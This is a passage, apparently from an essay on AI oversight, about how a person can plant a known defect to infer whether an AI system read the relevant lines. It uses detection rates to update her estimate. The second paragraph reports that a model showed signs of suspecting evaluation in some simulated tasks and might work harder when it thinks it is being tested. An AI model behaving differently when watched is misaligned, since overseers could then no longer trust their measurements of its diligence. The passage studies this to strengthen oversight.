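She can also plant a problem whose answer she knows. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, systems reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time if they had read all the lines needed to spot it, and 1.8% of the time if they had not. Suppose she starts with a 50% estimate that the system will read those lines. A report of the defect raises her estimate to 98%, and silence lowers it to 15%. She can therefore interpret silence without knowing the system's costs or motives, as long as the measured rates apply to her system and task.

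Those rates may not carry over if the system recognises a test. In 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs in Astra's reasoning that it suspected an evaluation. The figure was 0.76% for the original work, which a mixture of models had done. A system that searches more carefully when it suspects a test would look more diligent than it is. The planted defect should therefore look like one the firm's accountants could have made, and she should repeat the check when the developer updates the model.
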